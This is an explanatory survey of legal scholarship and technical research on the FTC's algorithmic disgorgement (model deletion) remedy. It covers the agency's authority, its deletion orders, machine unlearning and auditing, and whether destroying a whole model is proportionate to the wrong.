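# Scholarly reception and criticism of Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's algorithmic disgorgement proposal

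## What Slaughter proposed and whether the FTC has the power to order it

Algorithmic disgorgement is Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's name for an order that makes a company delete illegally collected data and the algorithms it built with them. Slaughter sat on the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, and was its acting chair for part of 2021. The FTC had already used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Slaughter gave it a name and a rationale, and urged the agency to use it widely. Legal scholars and computer scientists have since responded to her proposal, often calling the remedy model deletion. Early responses were mostly favorable, and later ones were more guarded. They disagree about whether the FTC has the power to order deletion, whether engineers can remove unlawful data from a model without destroying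 it, whether destruction is too harsh for the violation, and whether the remedy should apply to generative AI systems, which companies train on text and pictures copied from much of the web.

### Why a model outlives its data

A machine-learning model is a program that developers create by training it on examples, called training data, instead of writing its rules themselves. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, illustrates training with handwritten numerals. A computer guesses the digit in each of many images and adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. The weights set the strength of the connections between the model's simulated neurons, and so determine what output follows from a given input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, and training one can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

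An order to delete only the data would let a company keep the model it had collected the data to build. A trained model works without its training data, so the company could erase every photograph it used and still run, copy, license or sell the model. Anyone who holds the weights can reproduce most of what the model does without paying to train it again. The weights also retain traces of the data, which the law professor Tiffany Li calls the "algorithmic shadow".

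### Slaughter's argument

*Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021) surveys the harm that automated decisions can do in hiring, credit, health care and housing. It discusses algorithmic disgorgement in only one paragraph, within a discussion of section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Their premise was that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it develops with them.

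Their example was Everalbum, the maker of the photo-storage app Ever. The company had trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures so that the app could group photos by the person in them. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it would apply face recognition and about whether it deleted their pictures when they deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the improperly kept pictures and any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. Slaughter and her co-authors wanted other companies tempted by illicit data collection to conclude that it was "not worth it."

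The first reason in that paragraph is that nobody should keep the proceeds of a violation, and the second is that companies should expect violations to leave them worse off. These reasons can support different orders, because taking back a gain is limited to the size of the gain, while deterrence can justify taking more.

In February 2021, in what Orrick's *FTC Chairwoman Slaughter Sets Sights on Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Oversight* (2021) describes as her first major remarks as acting chair, Slaughter stressed taking away what companies gain from misconduct. In the central passage, which the privacy lawyers Hutson and Winters (2022) quote in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, she said that the FTC routinely makes deceptive sellers give up the money consumers paid them, and that it should apply the same principle to data and the algorithms derived from it. In an interview later that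 year for Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, she put more weight on incentives, saying that the agency should ask why companies collect data they shouldn't and address "not just the surface-level practice".

Section 5 also covers unfair practices, meaning those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by countervailing benefits. Slaughter and colleagues thought that secretly recording people to feed an algorithm could be unfair. If so, her premise extends to companies that never promised their users anything.

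### The orders

Rohit Chopra, a fellow commissioner, had made much the same complaint two years before the article appeared. In 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Chopra dissented, partly because the fine left Google with the extra value of a predictive algorithm it had trained on the data. He also dissented from that year's settlement with Facebook, which paid $5 billion but kept the technology it had derived from user data. When the FTC announced the Everalbum terms in January 2021, Chopra wrote that the company would "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and called the change "an important course correction".

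By then the FTC had issued one deletion order, against Cambridge Analytica. According to Commissioner Noah Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* (2019), the company and its partners paid people a few dollars to take surveys through a Facebook app, promised not to download their names or other identifying information, and took their Facebook IDs anyway. The app collected data from about 250,000 to 270,000 users and from 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. Its developer used the survey answers and the users' "likes" to train an algorithm that predicted personality, and the partners matched the scores to voter records. In the FTC's *Final Order* (2019), the commissioners, including Slaughter and Chopra, gave the company ten days to destroy the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that originated even partly from the data.

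Wilf-Townsend's survey of later cases yields the following list. All the orders after Cambridge Analytica were settlements.

| Company | Business | Date of order | Who issued it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Political consultancy | November 2019 | FTC |
| Everalbum | Photo storage | May 2021 (proposed in January) | FTC |
| WW International and Kurbo | Weight-loss app for children | March 2022 | Federal court |
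| Ring | Home cameras | June 2023 | Federal court |
| Edmodo | Educational technology | June 2023 | Federal court |
| Rite Aid | Pharmacies | February 2024 | Federal court |
| X-Mode | Location-data broker | April 2024 | FTC |
| Avast | Antivirus software | June 2024 | FTC |
| Gravy Analytics | Data broker | January 2025 | FTC |
| Mobilewalla | Data broker | January 2025 | FTC |

The wording changed little from case to case. Several orders require the company to destroy "affected work product", meaning models or algorithms it developed "in whole or in part" with the data at issue, though the Ring order made an exception where deletion is technically infeasible. Wilf-Townsend places Slaughter's article after the WW settlement, but she published it in August 2021, generalising from two earlier orders, and the settlement came in March 2022.

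The FTC also did not seek model deletion every time it could have. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant. The order restricted how Amazon could use such recordings in future training but did not require changes to its existing models.

President Trump removed Slaughter from the Commission in March 2025, and her challenge reached the Supreme Court as *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case was about whether a president may dismiss a commissioner without cause, so it has no direct bearing on what the FTC may order a company to delete.

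### The FTC's authority

Slaughter and her co-authors based the FTC's authority to order deletion on its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", citing two court decisions in a footnote. In *Telebrands Corp. v. FTC* (2006), a federal appeals court accepted that an FTC order may contain provisions broader than the conduct it condemns. In *FTC v. Ruberoid Co.* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the agency need not stay in the "narrow lane" a wrongdoer has travelled and may close every road to the same goal. Lawyers call such provisions "fencing-in". However, courts will not uphold a remedy that has "no reasonable relation" to the unlawful practice, according to an outline of the law by the American advertisers' association (ANA, 2025).

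The doctrine fits deletion only roughly. Slaughter's two quotations concern how broadly an order may restrict a company's future conduct, whereas a deletion order destroys something the company has already made. But the FTC also permanently barred Cambridge Analytica from using, selling or benefiting from the data and any information derived from them. A company under that ban has no lawful use for a model that embodies the data, and destroying the model makes the ban much easier to enforce. The doctrine could therefore cover deletion as a way of restricting future conduct.

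Goland (2024), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, likewise places the orders under a "broad authority" to grant reasonably tailored relief, the same formulation Slaughter uses. But Wilf-Townsend cites him for the observation that no company had challenged the FTC's authority, so the agency had never had to name a specific source for it.

Cambridge Analytica is the closest to an exception. The company did not consent to the order, although Wilf-Townsend calls it a consent order. It had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, never answered the complaint that the FTC issued in July 2019, and did not oppose the agency lawyers' motion for a decision without a hearing. The FTC's rules then allowed the commissioners to take the alleged facts as true and rule on them, which they did in November 2019. The confusion may come from the fact that the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, and the app's developer,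 Aleksandr Kogan, did settle, as the FTC explained in its summary of the case.

A Commission decision comes with reasons, and National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material* ranks a Commission opinion above negotiated settlements as precedent. Phillips based the order on the FTC's statutory power to order a company to cease and desist from deception, and on Supreme Court decisions, including *Ruberoid*, that let the agency write orders broad enough to prevent similar violations. Slaughter's theory therefore had official backing before her article appeared. But Phillips only described the deletion clause. He offered no separate argument for extending it to algorithms, and because the company was bankrupt, nobody had pressed him for one.

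No court had tested the theory when Wilf-Townsend published in 2025. The FTC settles almost all of its privacy cases. Judges entered four of the orders in the table, but on terms both sides had already agreed to.

The Supreme Court has, however, narrowed a related power. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency go straight to court for an injunction. *FTC Antitrust Enforcement Post-AMG Capital Management, Some Assembly Required* (Hahm, Gilman and Stanton, 2021) recounts that the FTC also used the section to recover money for around forty years. On April 22, 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the justices held unanimously that section 13(b) does not authorise monetary relief. The ruling is a problem for Slaughter's proposal if "disgorgement" is taken literally. She had justified deletion two months earlier by comparing it with the recovery of money, and the FTC could no longer recover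 money under the provision it had favoured.

Wilf-Townsend replies that deletion is a non-monetary, forward-looking remedy because it prevents present and future use of a model. The Court expressly left the FTC free to seek forward-looking injunctions. Hutson and Winters were less settled in an early conference draft from 2022, which they expected to revise substantially. They wrote in one place that *AMG* rules the remedy out under section 13(b), and in another that the remedy is, "critically", not monetary. Wilf-Townsend cites their 2024 article to support his reading.

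His reading looks stronger, since an injunction that is expensive to obey is still not a money judgment. A sceptical judge might still look past the order's form, because Slaughter's aim is to take away value that the company acquired in the past. The law firm Wiley remarked in *Facial Recognition Tech and Biometrics Under Scrutiny at FTC* that losing an algorithm may burden a company more than a payment would.

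Even if the FTC lost on this point, much of the practice could continue. *AMG* concerns what the FTC can get from a court under section 13(b), and six of the ten orders in the table came from the Commission itself, under section 5. Hutson and Winters also note that a court may grant further equitable relief when a company violates a final Commission order, and they think that could include deletion. In cases under section 13(b), the judge would weigh the interests of the parties and the public, which Wilf-Townsend describes as essentially a policy inquiry. On that view, the FTC can probably ask for deletion, and it is harder to say when a judge should grant it.

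Hutson and Winters called on Congress and the states to write the remedy into law, which would "insulate it from potential challenge" instead of leaving it dependent on such predictions. The law could make it a remedy for enforcers or, following Li, a right that individuals could invoke. They also wanted firmer underlying rules. They thought the WW case was easy to win because the federal children's privacy statute spells out what a company must do, and adults have no equivalent. No legislature had adopted a deletion statute by the time of Wilf-Townsend's survey. The FTC had raised the possibility of a regulation in August 2022, but according to Crowell's *The Supreme Court Limits FTC's §13(b) Powers*, FTC rulemaking generally takes a long formal process, and opponents can challenge the final rule in court.

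### Whether deletion replaced lost monetary relief

In *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls*, a review for the online law journal Jotwell, Margot Kaminski (2025) thinks this legal debate has overlooked an institutional explanation for the FTC's use of deletion. The agency used deletion more after it lost monetary remedies in 2021. She suggests that Chopra and Slaughter may have been building a replacement tool as the courts took others away.

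The dates are evidence against this account of where the remedy came from. The FTC issued the Cambridge Analytica order seventeen months before *AMG*. The final Everalbum order followed *AMG* by two weeks, but the FTC had already settled on deletion in January, when it published *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021) in the Federal Register on January 25. A commissioner could have seen the ruling coming, since the litigation was already under way. Chopra's dissents are harder to reconcile with the account, because in 2019 he was objecting to cases in which the FTC had obtained money, including a great deal from Facebook, on the grounds that the companies kept their algorithms after they paid.

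Kaminski's suggestion better explains what happened next. Eight of the ten orders came after *AMG*, and Chopra was openly looking for substitutes. *The Case for Resurrecting the FTC Act's Penalty Offense Authority*, which he wrote with Samuel Levine, opens with the ruling and argues for reviving a neglected power to seek fines. Levine later directed the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, and in a 2022 speech he praised model deletion as a way to "reverse structural incentives" to collect and abuse data.

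Some companies still had to pay as well as delete. WW paid $1.5 million in penalties and destroyed its models, according to DataEthics' *Deceptive data practices can lead to AI model destruction*, and Avast paid $16.5 million. The faster pace of deletion orders also has a rival explanation. Lina Khan, a reform-minded chair who had once worked for Chopra, took over the FTC in 2021, and the agency might well have ordered more deletions under her whatever the Supreme Court had decided.

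## Whether unlawful data can be removed without destroying the model

Slaughter based her case for deletion on what a company gains by breaking the law, whereas Li focused on what happens to the people in the data. In the law-review article *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), Li argued that the algorithmic shadow, which outlasts the data, undermines the legal right to have personal data deleted. Someone may have their data deleted and still be harmed by a biased system that the data helped to shape. Li concluded that privacy law should also provide for destroying the model, both as a remedy regulators could impose and as a right individuals could claim.

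She concedes that the remedy has drawbacks, including the burden on small companies and innovation. A start-up may own only one model and, unlike a large company, may be unable to pay to train a replacement.

The individual right is harder to defend than an order against a wrongdoer, because a model usually draws on the data of thousands or millions of people and any of them could invoke the right. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it would probably be "extreme" and "over-broad" to read the regulation as requiring a company to erase a whole model at one person's request. Li's right would be far more workable if the company could remove one person's data without destroying the model. But in her abstract she gives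 "algorithmic disgorgement" and "machine unlearning" as other names for algorithmic destruction, although engineers developed machine unlearning to avoid destroying models.

### Deleting, retraining and unlearning

Deletion erases a model's weights. Retraining also erases them, then builds a new model from the remaining data. Unlearning keeps the model and tries to remove the influence of particular data. The FTC's usual order requires only deletion, and a company that complies can retrain on data it holds lawfully. Failures of unlearning therefore don't prevent the kind of order Slaughter wanted, but they matter to a company that hopes to keep its model and to a judge looking for a milder remedy.

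Erasing a file is easy, but a company may have trouble finding every file it must delete. Developers often start a new model from an old one's weights, or train one model to imitate another's answers. An order covering anything developed "in whole or in part" with the data arguably reaches all these later models, and a company with poor records may not know which of its products contain them.

Copies outside the company are a bigger problem. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them has a working copy. The Ring order, for example, binds the company, its staff, and people acting in concert with it who have notice of the order. Those groups would not ordinarily include someone who had already downloaded a model. A similar order could stop a developer from distributing an open-weight model, but it probably could not recall existing copies. The developer would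 still lose its own right to use the model, which serves Slaughter's purpose, but the shadow that concerns Li would remain in the downloaded copies.

The main obstacle to retraining is cost. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), a survey by Achille, Kearns and two other researchers at Amazon, notes that a retrained model can also behave differently enough from the old one to disrupt the products built on it, even if the company trains it on exactly the same data. Copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints, reduce the expense because the company can restart from the last one made before it used the unlawful data, but this helps only if it used those data late in training.

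The company must also know which data to leave out. Bogen and colleagues point out that training sets seldom record whose data each item is. Even when asked to remove one person's photographs, the company must decide whether that covers family pictures, or pictures with the person in the background.

### Methods for removing data

Achille and colleagues use "disgorgement" for something close to the opposite of what Slaughter meant, which was that the company loses the model. A revised version of their survey (2024) defines model disgorgement as reducing or eliminating the effects of improperly used data "with minimal degradation in the model performance", so the company keeps a model that works about as well as before. Their employer, Amazon, had an interest in the question because it owns Ring.

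They sort the available methods by how firm a guarantee each one gives and by when the company has to act.

| Method | How it works | Guarantee | When the company must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Discard the model and train a new one on the remaining data | Certain | After the problem appears |
| Selective forgetting | Estimate how the data changed the weights and reverse the change | Probabilistic | After the problem appears |
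| Sharding | Train separate submodels on separate portions of the data | Certain | Before training |
| Differential privacy | Add noise during training so that no small portion of the data has much effect | Probabilistic | During training |
| Dataset emulation | Replace the data with synthetic data that resemble them | Certain | Before training |

Sharding, which they call compartmentalization, is the easiest method to understand. The developer divides the training data into portions called shards, trains a submodel on each, and combines the submodels' answers when someone uses the system. Each record influences only the submodel trained on it, so the developer can remove the record's influence with certainty by retraining or dropping that submodel. In image classification tests, removing a record from a sharded system took as little as 0.3% of the computation needed for full retraining.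 Sharding reduces accuracy, however, because submodels trained on small shards are weaker. Using many submodels also requires more storage and makes the system slower to answer.

In a system with 20 equal shards, removing one record means retraining one submodel, or 5% of the system. If the company must remove 60 records scattered at random, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is 0.95^60, or about 0.05, so on average the removal affects about 19 of the 20 shards. The number of randomly placed records needed to affect 95% of the shards grows in proportion to the number of shards, at about three records per shard, so a system with 10,000 shards reaches that point at about 30,000 records. The Cambridge Analytica order concerned data from more than 50 million people. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that the company has to retrain from scratch once the unlawful data touch every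 shard.

Sharding therefore suits Li's individual right, if requests are few, much better than it suits the violations the FTC has pursued. It could still suit those violations if the company has kept the unlawful data together. Achille and colleagues recommend giving data under an expiring licence its own shard, which the developer can then drop with almost no extra work. This design might have suited Ring's violation, since the order covered recordings the company had collected before March 2018, and recordings are easy to sort by date. But a shard filled from a single source tends to produce a poor submodel, and a company would have to guess which of its data a regulator might later condemn.

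A developer would also have to choose sharding before training a model, because it cannot add the method to a finished one. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 405B, a large language model that Meta trained without sharding. For a model like that, selective forgetting is the only method in the table that keeps the existing model.

Selective forgetting rests on the idea that each record changes the model's weights slightly during training. A developer that can calculate this change can reverse it, then add noise to cover any error in the calculation. The calculation is exact for simple statistical models but very hard for large neural networks, because the effect of one record depends on the rest of a long and complicated training process. Success is also easy to misjudge. After forgetting a photograph of a dog, a model should usually still recognise the dog, as it would have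 if trained without the photograph. If it calls the dog a cat, the developer has damaged the model without necessarily removing the photograph's influence, and may have made it easier to detect that the photograph was in the training data.

The other two methods are meant to make later removal unnecessary. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that no single record has more than a negligible effect on the model, but the guarantee weakens for groups of records and can become worthless for large ones, so it has the same difficulty with mass violations as sharding. In the survey's own test of dataset emulation, a model trained on synthetic pictures of flowers classified real flowers correctly 52% of the time, compared with 96% for a model trained on the originals. Dataset emulation might not satisfy the FTC either, since a company that generates synthetic data from unlawful data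 has arguably still developed its model "in part" with the unlawful data.

### Removing information and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues, a group of more than thirty computer scientists and legal scholars, including some at Google and Microsoft, think the term "machine unlearning" covers two different goals. Removal means that particular data no longer influence the model's weights. Suppression means that the model, or the system around it, does not produce certain outputs. Most generative AI methods that researchers call unlearning aim at suppression. Some train the model further to avoid a topic, and others filter its answers without changing the model.

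Suppressing a model's outputs cannot replace removing the data when the company made the model unlawfully. If Everalbum's wrong was training on users' pictures without their agreement, filtering the outputs would not remedy it. A filter may even require the company to keep the data, since the system has to recognise what it is supposed to block.

Removing data from a model does not guarantee what the model will output. A model may produce a particular phone number after its developer has removed every record containing it, because the model has learned from other records what phone numbers look like. It may also infer someone's health from what the user types about that person and what it has learned about similar people. Bogen and colleagues trained no new models to show this, but they cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can draw something very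 like Mickey Mouse, apparently because people publish their holiday photos from Disney World.

Whether data must be removed or only suppressed depends on the law. In its 2019 ruling on the "right to be forgotten", the European Union's highest court accepted suppression. It required Google to keep certain results from searchers in the relevant countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. The FTC's deletion orders concern what a company made with unlawful data, so only removal would meet their terms. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, though they think a court could reasonably accept a best effort for some purposes.

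### How well unlearning works

Experiments since then have mostly supported the doubts about suppression. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), an audit of published language models produced with eight unlearning methods, observes that the standard benchmarks measure success by a model's outputs. A model can pass them and still hold the knowledge internally. The audit also describes earlier experiments in which a few rounds of further training restored supposedly forgotten material.

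Unlearned material can return even when nobody tries to recover it. Companies routinely compress a language model before release by storing each weight less precisely, a process called quantization. Unlearning tends to change the weights only slightly, and the rounding can erase those changes. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, note that compression damages the forgetting more than the model's general usefulness. They reduced the problem by changing only the layers that matter most for the unwanted material. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that another new method keeps memorisation low after heavy compression, but the score for remembered facts rose by about 9 points, to 29, on a benchmark of news articles, while it fell by about 5, to 25, on a benchmark of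 books.

In tests on the language model Llama-2-7b, *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that gradient ascent, which trains a model to do badly on the unwanted text, seemed to produce almost complete forgetting even after heavy compression. But methods like this, which do nothing to protect the model's other abilities, can get low memorisation scores by substantially degrading the whole model. A company that used one to avoid destroying its model could still lose much of the model's usefulness.

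The results are better for methods that come with a mathematical proof. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested methods with and without one on a standard set of images and on text from Shakespeare. In each run they added a random half of some candidate batches to the training data, trained a model, and had the algorithm unlearn those batches. They then tried to tell from the finished model which batches they had added. If unlearning works, they should do little better than chance.

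They expressed the results as a lower bound on epsilon. An epsilon of zero means that the unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. Otherwise, any outcome may be up to e^epsilon times as likely for one model as for the other. Methods with a proof had very small bounds, consistent with their guarantees. For methods without one, the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10^21, a guarantee that loose would be meaningless. The methods with proofs do not yet help much with the models regulators worry about, because most of the proofs rely on mathematical assumptions that large neural networks do not satisfy.

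### Whether an auditor can check

A regulator that accepted unlearning in place of deletion would need to know whether the company had carried it out. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, divides them into those that test a model's behaviour and those that examine its parameters. Behavioural tests are more convenient because an auditor can run them without access to the parameters, but the company controls the model's outputs. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, found that sham unlearning of image classifiers passed output-based checks about 97% of the time, whereas a check on the models' internal representations was 95% to 99% accurate.

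This helps an agency that can demand access, as the FTC could in a settlement. The auditor would need to run both the original and the altered model, so the company would have to keep a copy of the model the regulator objects to until the audit was over. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit instead requires many rounds of training and unlearning, which nobody will repeat on a model that costs a hundred million dollars to train. Their audit can show that an unlearning algorithm is unreliable in general, which might be reason enough for the FTC to refuse to accept that algorithm.

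Companies also have reasons to remove data incompletely. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, modelled unlearning as a game in which a company chooses how thoroughly to remove data and an auditor chooses how intensively to inspect. Thorough removal makes the company's model less accurate, but removing too little risks a fine. The auditor's tests give only probabilities, whereas a search of an ordinary database shows whether a record is still there. In this game, audits are more cost-effective when the auditor announces the inspection policy in advance than when it keeps it secret. The conclusion is plausible, but the exact results depend on a formula for lost accuracy that researchers derived for simpler models than today's neural networks.

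Deleting the whole model is easier to check in one respect, because nobody has to measure how much influence the unlawful data has left. But the regulator still has to trust that the company has found and erased every copy.

### The Ring and Alexa orders

The FTC has faced these difficulties in two settlements with Amazon companies, and handled them differently. Its *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) with Ring concerned videos that employees or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research. Ring had 30 days to delete the recordings and 90 days to delete affected work product, "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". To use the exception, Ring's chief executive had to identify each affected model, certify under penalty of perjury that deletion was infeasible, and give a reasonable explanation. The executive could rely on experts.

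The order does not define "technically infeasible". On a natural reading, the exception is narrow because it applies only if deleting the model is infeasible, and a company can nearly always delete a model it controls. The exception might cover software already installed in devices that Ring could no longer reach. It should not cover a model that Ring could delete but could not rid of the recordings, because the order requires Ring to delete the model itself. A company might read the exception more broadly, and the clause's only safeguard is the sworn statement. The order also covers only models that Ring had identified, or reasonably could identify, as products of the annotated videos, so poor record-keeping could reduce the number of models it reaches.

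The Alexa settlement let Amazon keep its existing models without having to show that removing the recordings' influence from them was infeasible. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), which the Department of Justice says a federal court later entered, required Amazon to delete voice recordings and location data when users asked, and children's data when their parents asked. Amazon may not use the deleted information to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models, but the order expressly allows it to use data products it had created before the deletion.

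## Whether deleting a whole model fits the wrong

If engineers cannot reliably remove unlawful data from a model, a regulator or judge has to decide whether the violation justifies destroying the whole model. Slaughter calls the remedy disgorgement, and courts have long had a measure for disgorgement that could help with that decision. The measure is "the net profit attributable to the underlying wrong", which Wilf-Townsend takes from the American Law Institute's Restatement of restitution law, an influential summary of court decisions.

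"Net" means that the wrongdoer can generally subtract its costs, and "attributable" means that the profit must have a close enough causal link to the wrong. If a company takes in $10 million from a product, spends $6 million making and selling it, and a quarter of the profit comes from an illegal act, disgorgement would take $1 million. The claimant needs only a reasonable approximation of the gain. The award can exceed what the victim lost, but courts try to remove the profit without adding a penalty. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Decision Deepens Circuit Split on Whether SEC Can Seek Disgorgement*, the Supreme Court also held the federal securities regulator to the remedy's "common-law limitations" in *Liu v. SEC* (2020).

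### The "no bad bytes" rule

Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion has no such limits. The usual order covers any model developed even partly with unlawful data, regardless of how much the data added to the model's value or whether the company knew the data were unlawful. He calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. If unlawful data added little to a model's value, deleting the model can cost the company far more than it gained from the violation. He says neither the law nor the logic of disgorgement supports the order in that case.

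Wilf-Townsend's example is the complete works of Shakespeare, which run to 884,647 words. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, 75 words make about 100 tokens, so the works come to about 1.18 million tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would supply about one in 11 million. If training on Shakespeare turned out to be unlawful, the rule would require deleting the whole model, including its ability to write software and translate, which it would probably have learned about as well without Shakespeare. Wilf-Townsend adds that a single unlawfully used blog post of 500 words would have the same effect.

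The percentage measures the quantity of data, and Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that their value also depends on quality. Small contributions can also add up. A developer that took all its data unlawfully could truthfully tell each person that their share hardly mattered. He answers that these people should bring their claims together. The FTC already does something similar when it challenges a company's whole practice of collecting data, so his example is less of a problem for FTC cases than for a single author's claim.

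Wilf-Townsend also thinks the FTC's past orders were arguably proportionate. Cambridge Analytica had invested heavily in getting Facebook data, apparently to build the targeting tools that the FTC later made it delete. Everalbum combined its users' pictures with public datasets, but anyone could use the public ones, so much of the commercial value of its face-recognition models probably came from the users' pictures. Wilf-Townsend has to infer this because the FTC's complaints include little about how the companies trained their models. He objects mainly to what the same wording would do to much larger models.

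The rule also makes the penalty depend on how much a company invested in the rest of its model. A company that mixes a few stolen files into a model costing $100 million stands to lose much more than one that builds a $100,000 model entirely from stolen files.

### Whether deterrence justifies the severity

Supporters of deletion could accept all this and still want a severe remedy, since Slaughter also wanted to discourage violations. Goland, whom Wilf-Townsend quotes, thinks the FTC's "massive fines" have generally failed to address privacy concerns. Hutson and Winters favour "strict and punitive enforcement". Wilf-Townsend agrees that a fine would have to be very large to deter as well as deletion does, and sees no reason to expect existing damages to reach that level. A fine would also not stop any continuing harm from the model.

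He replies that penalties meant to deter also need to be calibrated. Economists usually justify a penalty larger than the harm on the ground that many offenders escape. If a violation does $1 million of harm and enforcers catch one violator in four, a penalty of $4 million makes violators pay for the harm on average. A developer's loss from deleting a model has no fixed relation to the harm. Where the loss is far larger, developers may give up useful projects for fear of an accidental violation.

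This is a good argument against automatic deletion, but it is much weaker when a company deliberately deceives its users, because there is little reason to worry about discouraging deception too much.

### Wilf-Townsend's test

Wilf-Townsend would keep the remedy but have judges apply a test to it. He draws the test from equity, the body of law that gives judges discretion over remedies such as injunctions, and thinks agencies could use the test too.

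The judge would first roughly estimate what the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate. A precise figure is often unnecessary. A judge could be confident that one novel in GPT-4's training data, such as John Irving's *The Cider House Rules*, accounts for very little of the model's value, even though nobody can say exactly what the model is worth.

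Kaminski objects in her Jotwell review that this step brings back the valuation problems that deletion had let regulators avoid, and so could undo some of the remedy's main benefits. Data is hard to value. One method in the technical literature, the Shapley value, credits each data source with the average improvement it brings across every order in which a developer could add the sources. An exact calculation for 20 sources requires training and evaluating about a million models (2^20), one for each possible combination of sources, so researchers rely on approximations.

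Her objection matters most when the unlawful data account for an important part of a model's value but not all of it. A company might take a general-purpose model and fine-tune it (train it further) on unlawfully collected medical records. Most of the model's ability would come from its general training, but customers may be paying for what the medical records added. Wilf-Townsend concedes that such cases will take care, and points out that courts already make difficult valuations in ordinary disgorgement. A court could reduce the difficulty by making the company prove that the data added little, since the company has the training records. Regulators would then keep much of the simplicity that Kaminski values.

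If the data account for only a small part of the model's value, the judge would look for another reason to order deletion, such as culpability. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Amazon, which, according to the FTC, repeatedly found that Alexa was keeping location data users had asked it to delete, and each time failed to fix the problem. Amazon was a plausible candidate for deletion on this factor, but the FTC let it keep its existing models. Good faith counts against deletion. Developers often train on datasets that other people compiled, cannot trace every item, and face unsettled law about what they may use.

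The judge would then compare the harm of leaving the model in use with the hardship of deleting it, including hardship to outsiders. A model might expose many people's private information, or it might have valuable medical uses.

The last step is to look for a less burdensome order that would work well enough. A court could require filters, further training or unlearning, or it could make the developer pay a fee whenever the model produces protected material. Most of these measures only suppress outputs, so they would not remedy unlawful collection. Wilf-Townsend also accepts that a judge may sometimes prefer deletion because the alternatives are too hard to supervise.

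### Mistaken and knowing improvers

Property law has long dealt with people who add value to something that belongs to someone else. *Improvement Doctrines*, an article by Deepa Varadarajan, gives the examples of someone who makes a chair from a neighbour's trees and someone who builds on a neighbour's land. The owner can usually insist on an injunction, but courts make exceptions for some improvers.

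Wilf-Townsend compares model deletion with cases in which a building strays over a boundary. If the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive, and the builder did not know about the mistake, courts usually refuse to order removal and make the builder pay for the strip of land instead. He sees a rough parallel when the unlawful data are a small and not very valuable part of the training set, the developer had no reason to suspect them, retraining would be extremely expensive, and the model is unlikely to do the plaintiff much harm. But if users can extract someone's private information from the model and nobody can prevent it, a court might order deletion even against an innocent developer. Judges also start with a preference for removal, because the builder broke the law.

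The analogy helps developers less than it first appears, because the neighbour gets paid. Under *AMG*, a court cannot order such a payment in a section 13(b) case. Unless another law allows a monetary award, refusing deletion could let the developer keep both the model and the profit.

Emma Elder draws a harsher analogy in *Wrongful Improvers as a Guiding Principle* (2022). When someone knowingly improves another person's property, courts give the improved property to the original owner, however much its value has grown. Elder argues that companies that build algorithms from misappropriated consumer data are in the same position as the improver, and should forfeit their copies of the algorithms and all intellectual property rights in them, whether or not the data are biometric.

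Which of the two analogies fits depends largely on what the company knew. Wilf-Townsend himself suggests Elder's rule for a developer that had reason to think its use of the data was wrongful. Everalbum would have trouble claiming to be a mistaken builder if, as the FTC alleged, it misled the people whose pictures it used. Elder's rule fits deletion imperfectly, though, because it transfers the improved property to its rightful owner, while a deletion order gives the model to nobody. A model built from the data of millions of people also has no single rightful owner.

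### Deleting a model for what it does

All these arguments assume that the wrong lies in how the company got or kept its data. Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, argues that "algorithmic disgorgement" covers "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics". Her article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, which Kaminski's Jotwell review discusses, separates data-based disgorgement, which deletes a model because of how a company made it, from use-based disgorgement, which deletes a model because its use harms people.

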